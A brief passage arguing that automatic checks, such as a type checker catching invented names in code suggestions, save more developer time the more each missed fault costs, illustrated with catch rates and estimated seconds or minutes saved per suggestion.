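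Automatic checks also matter more when developers lose more time to each missed fault. Suppose a type checker raised the share of invented names caught from 95% to 99% without taking any of the developer's time. It would save about 8 seconds per suggestion if the developer lost 2 hours to each missed fault, and 1.4 minutes if the developer lost 20 hours.
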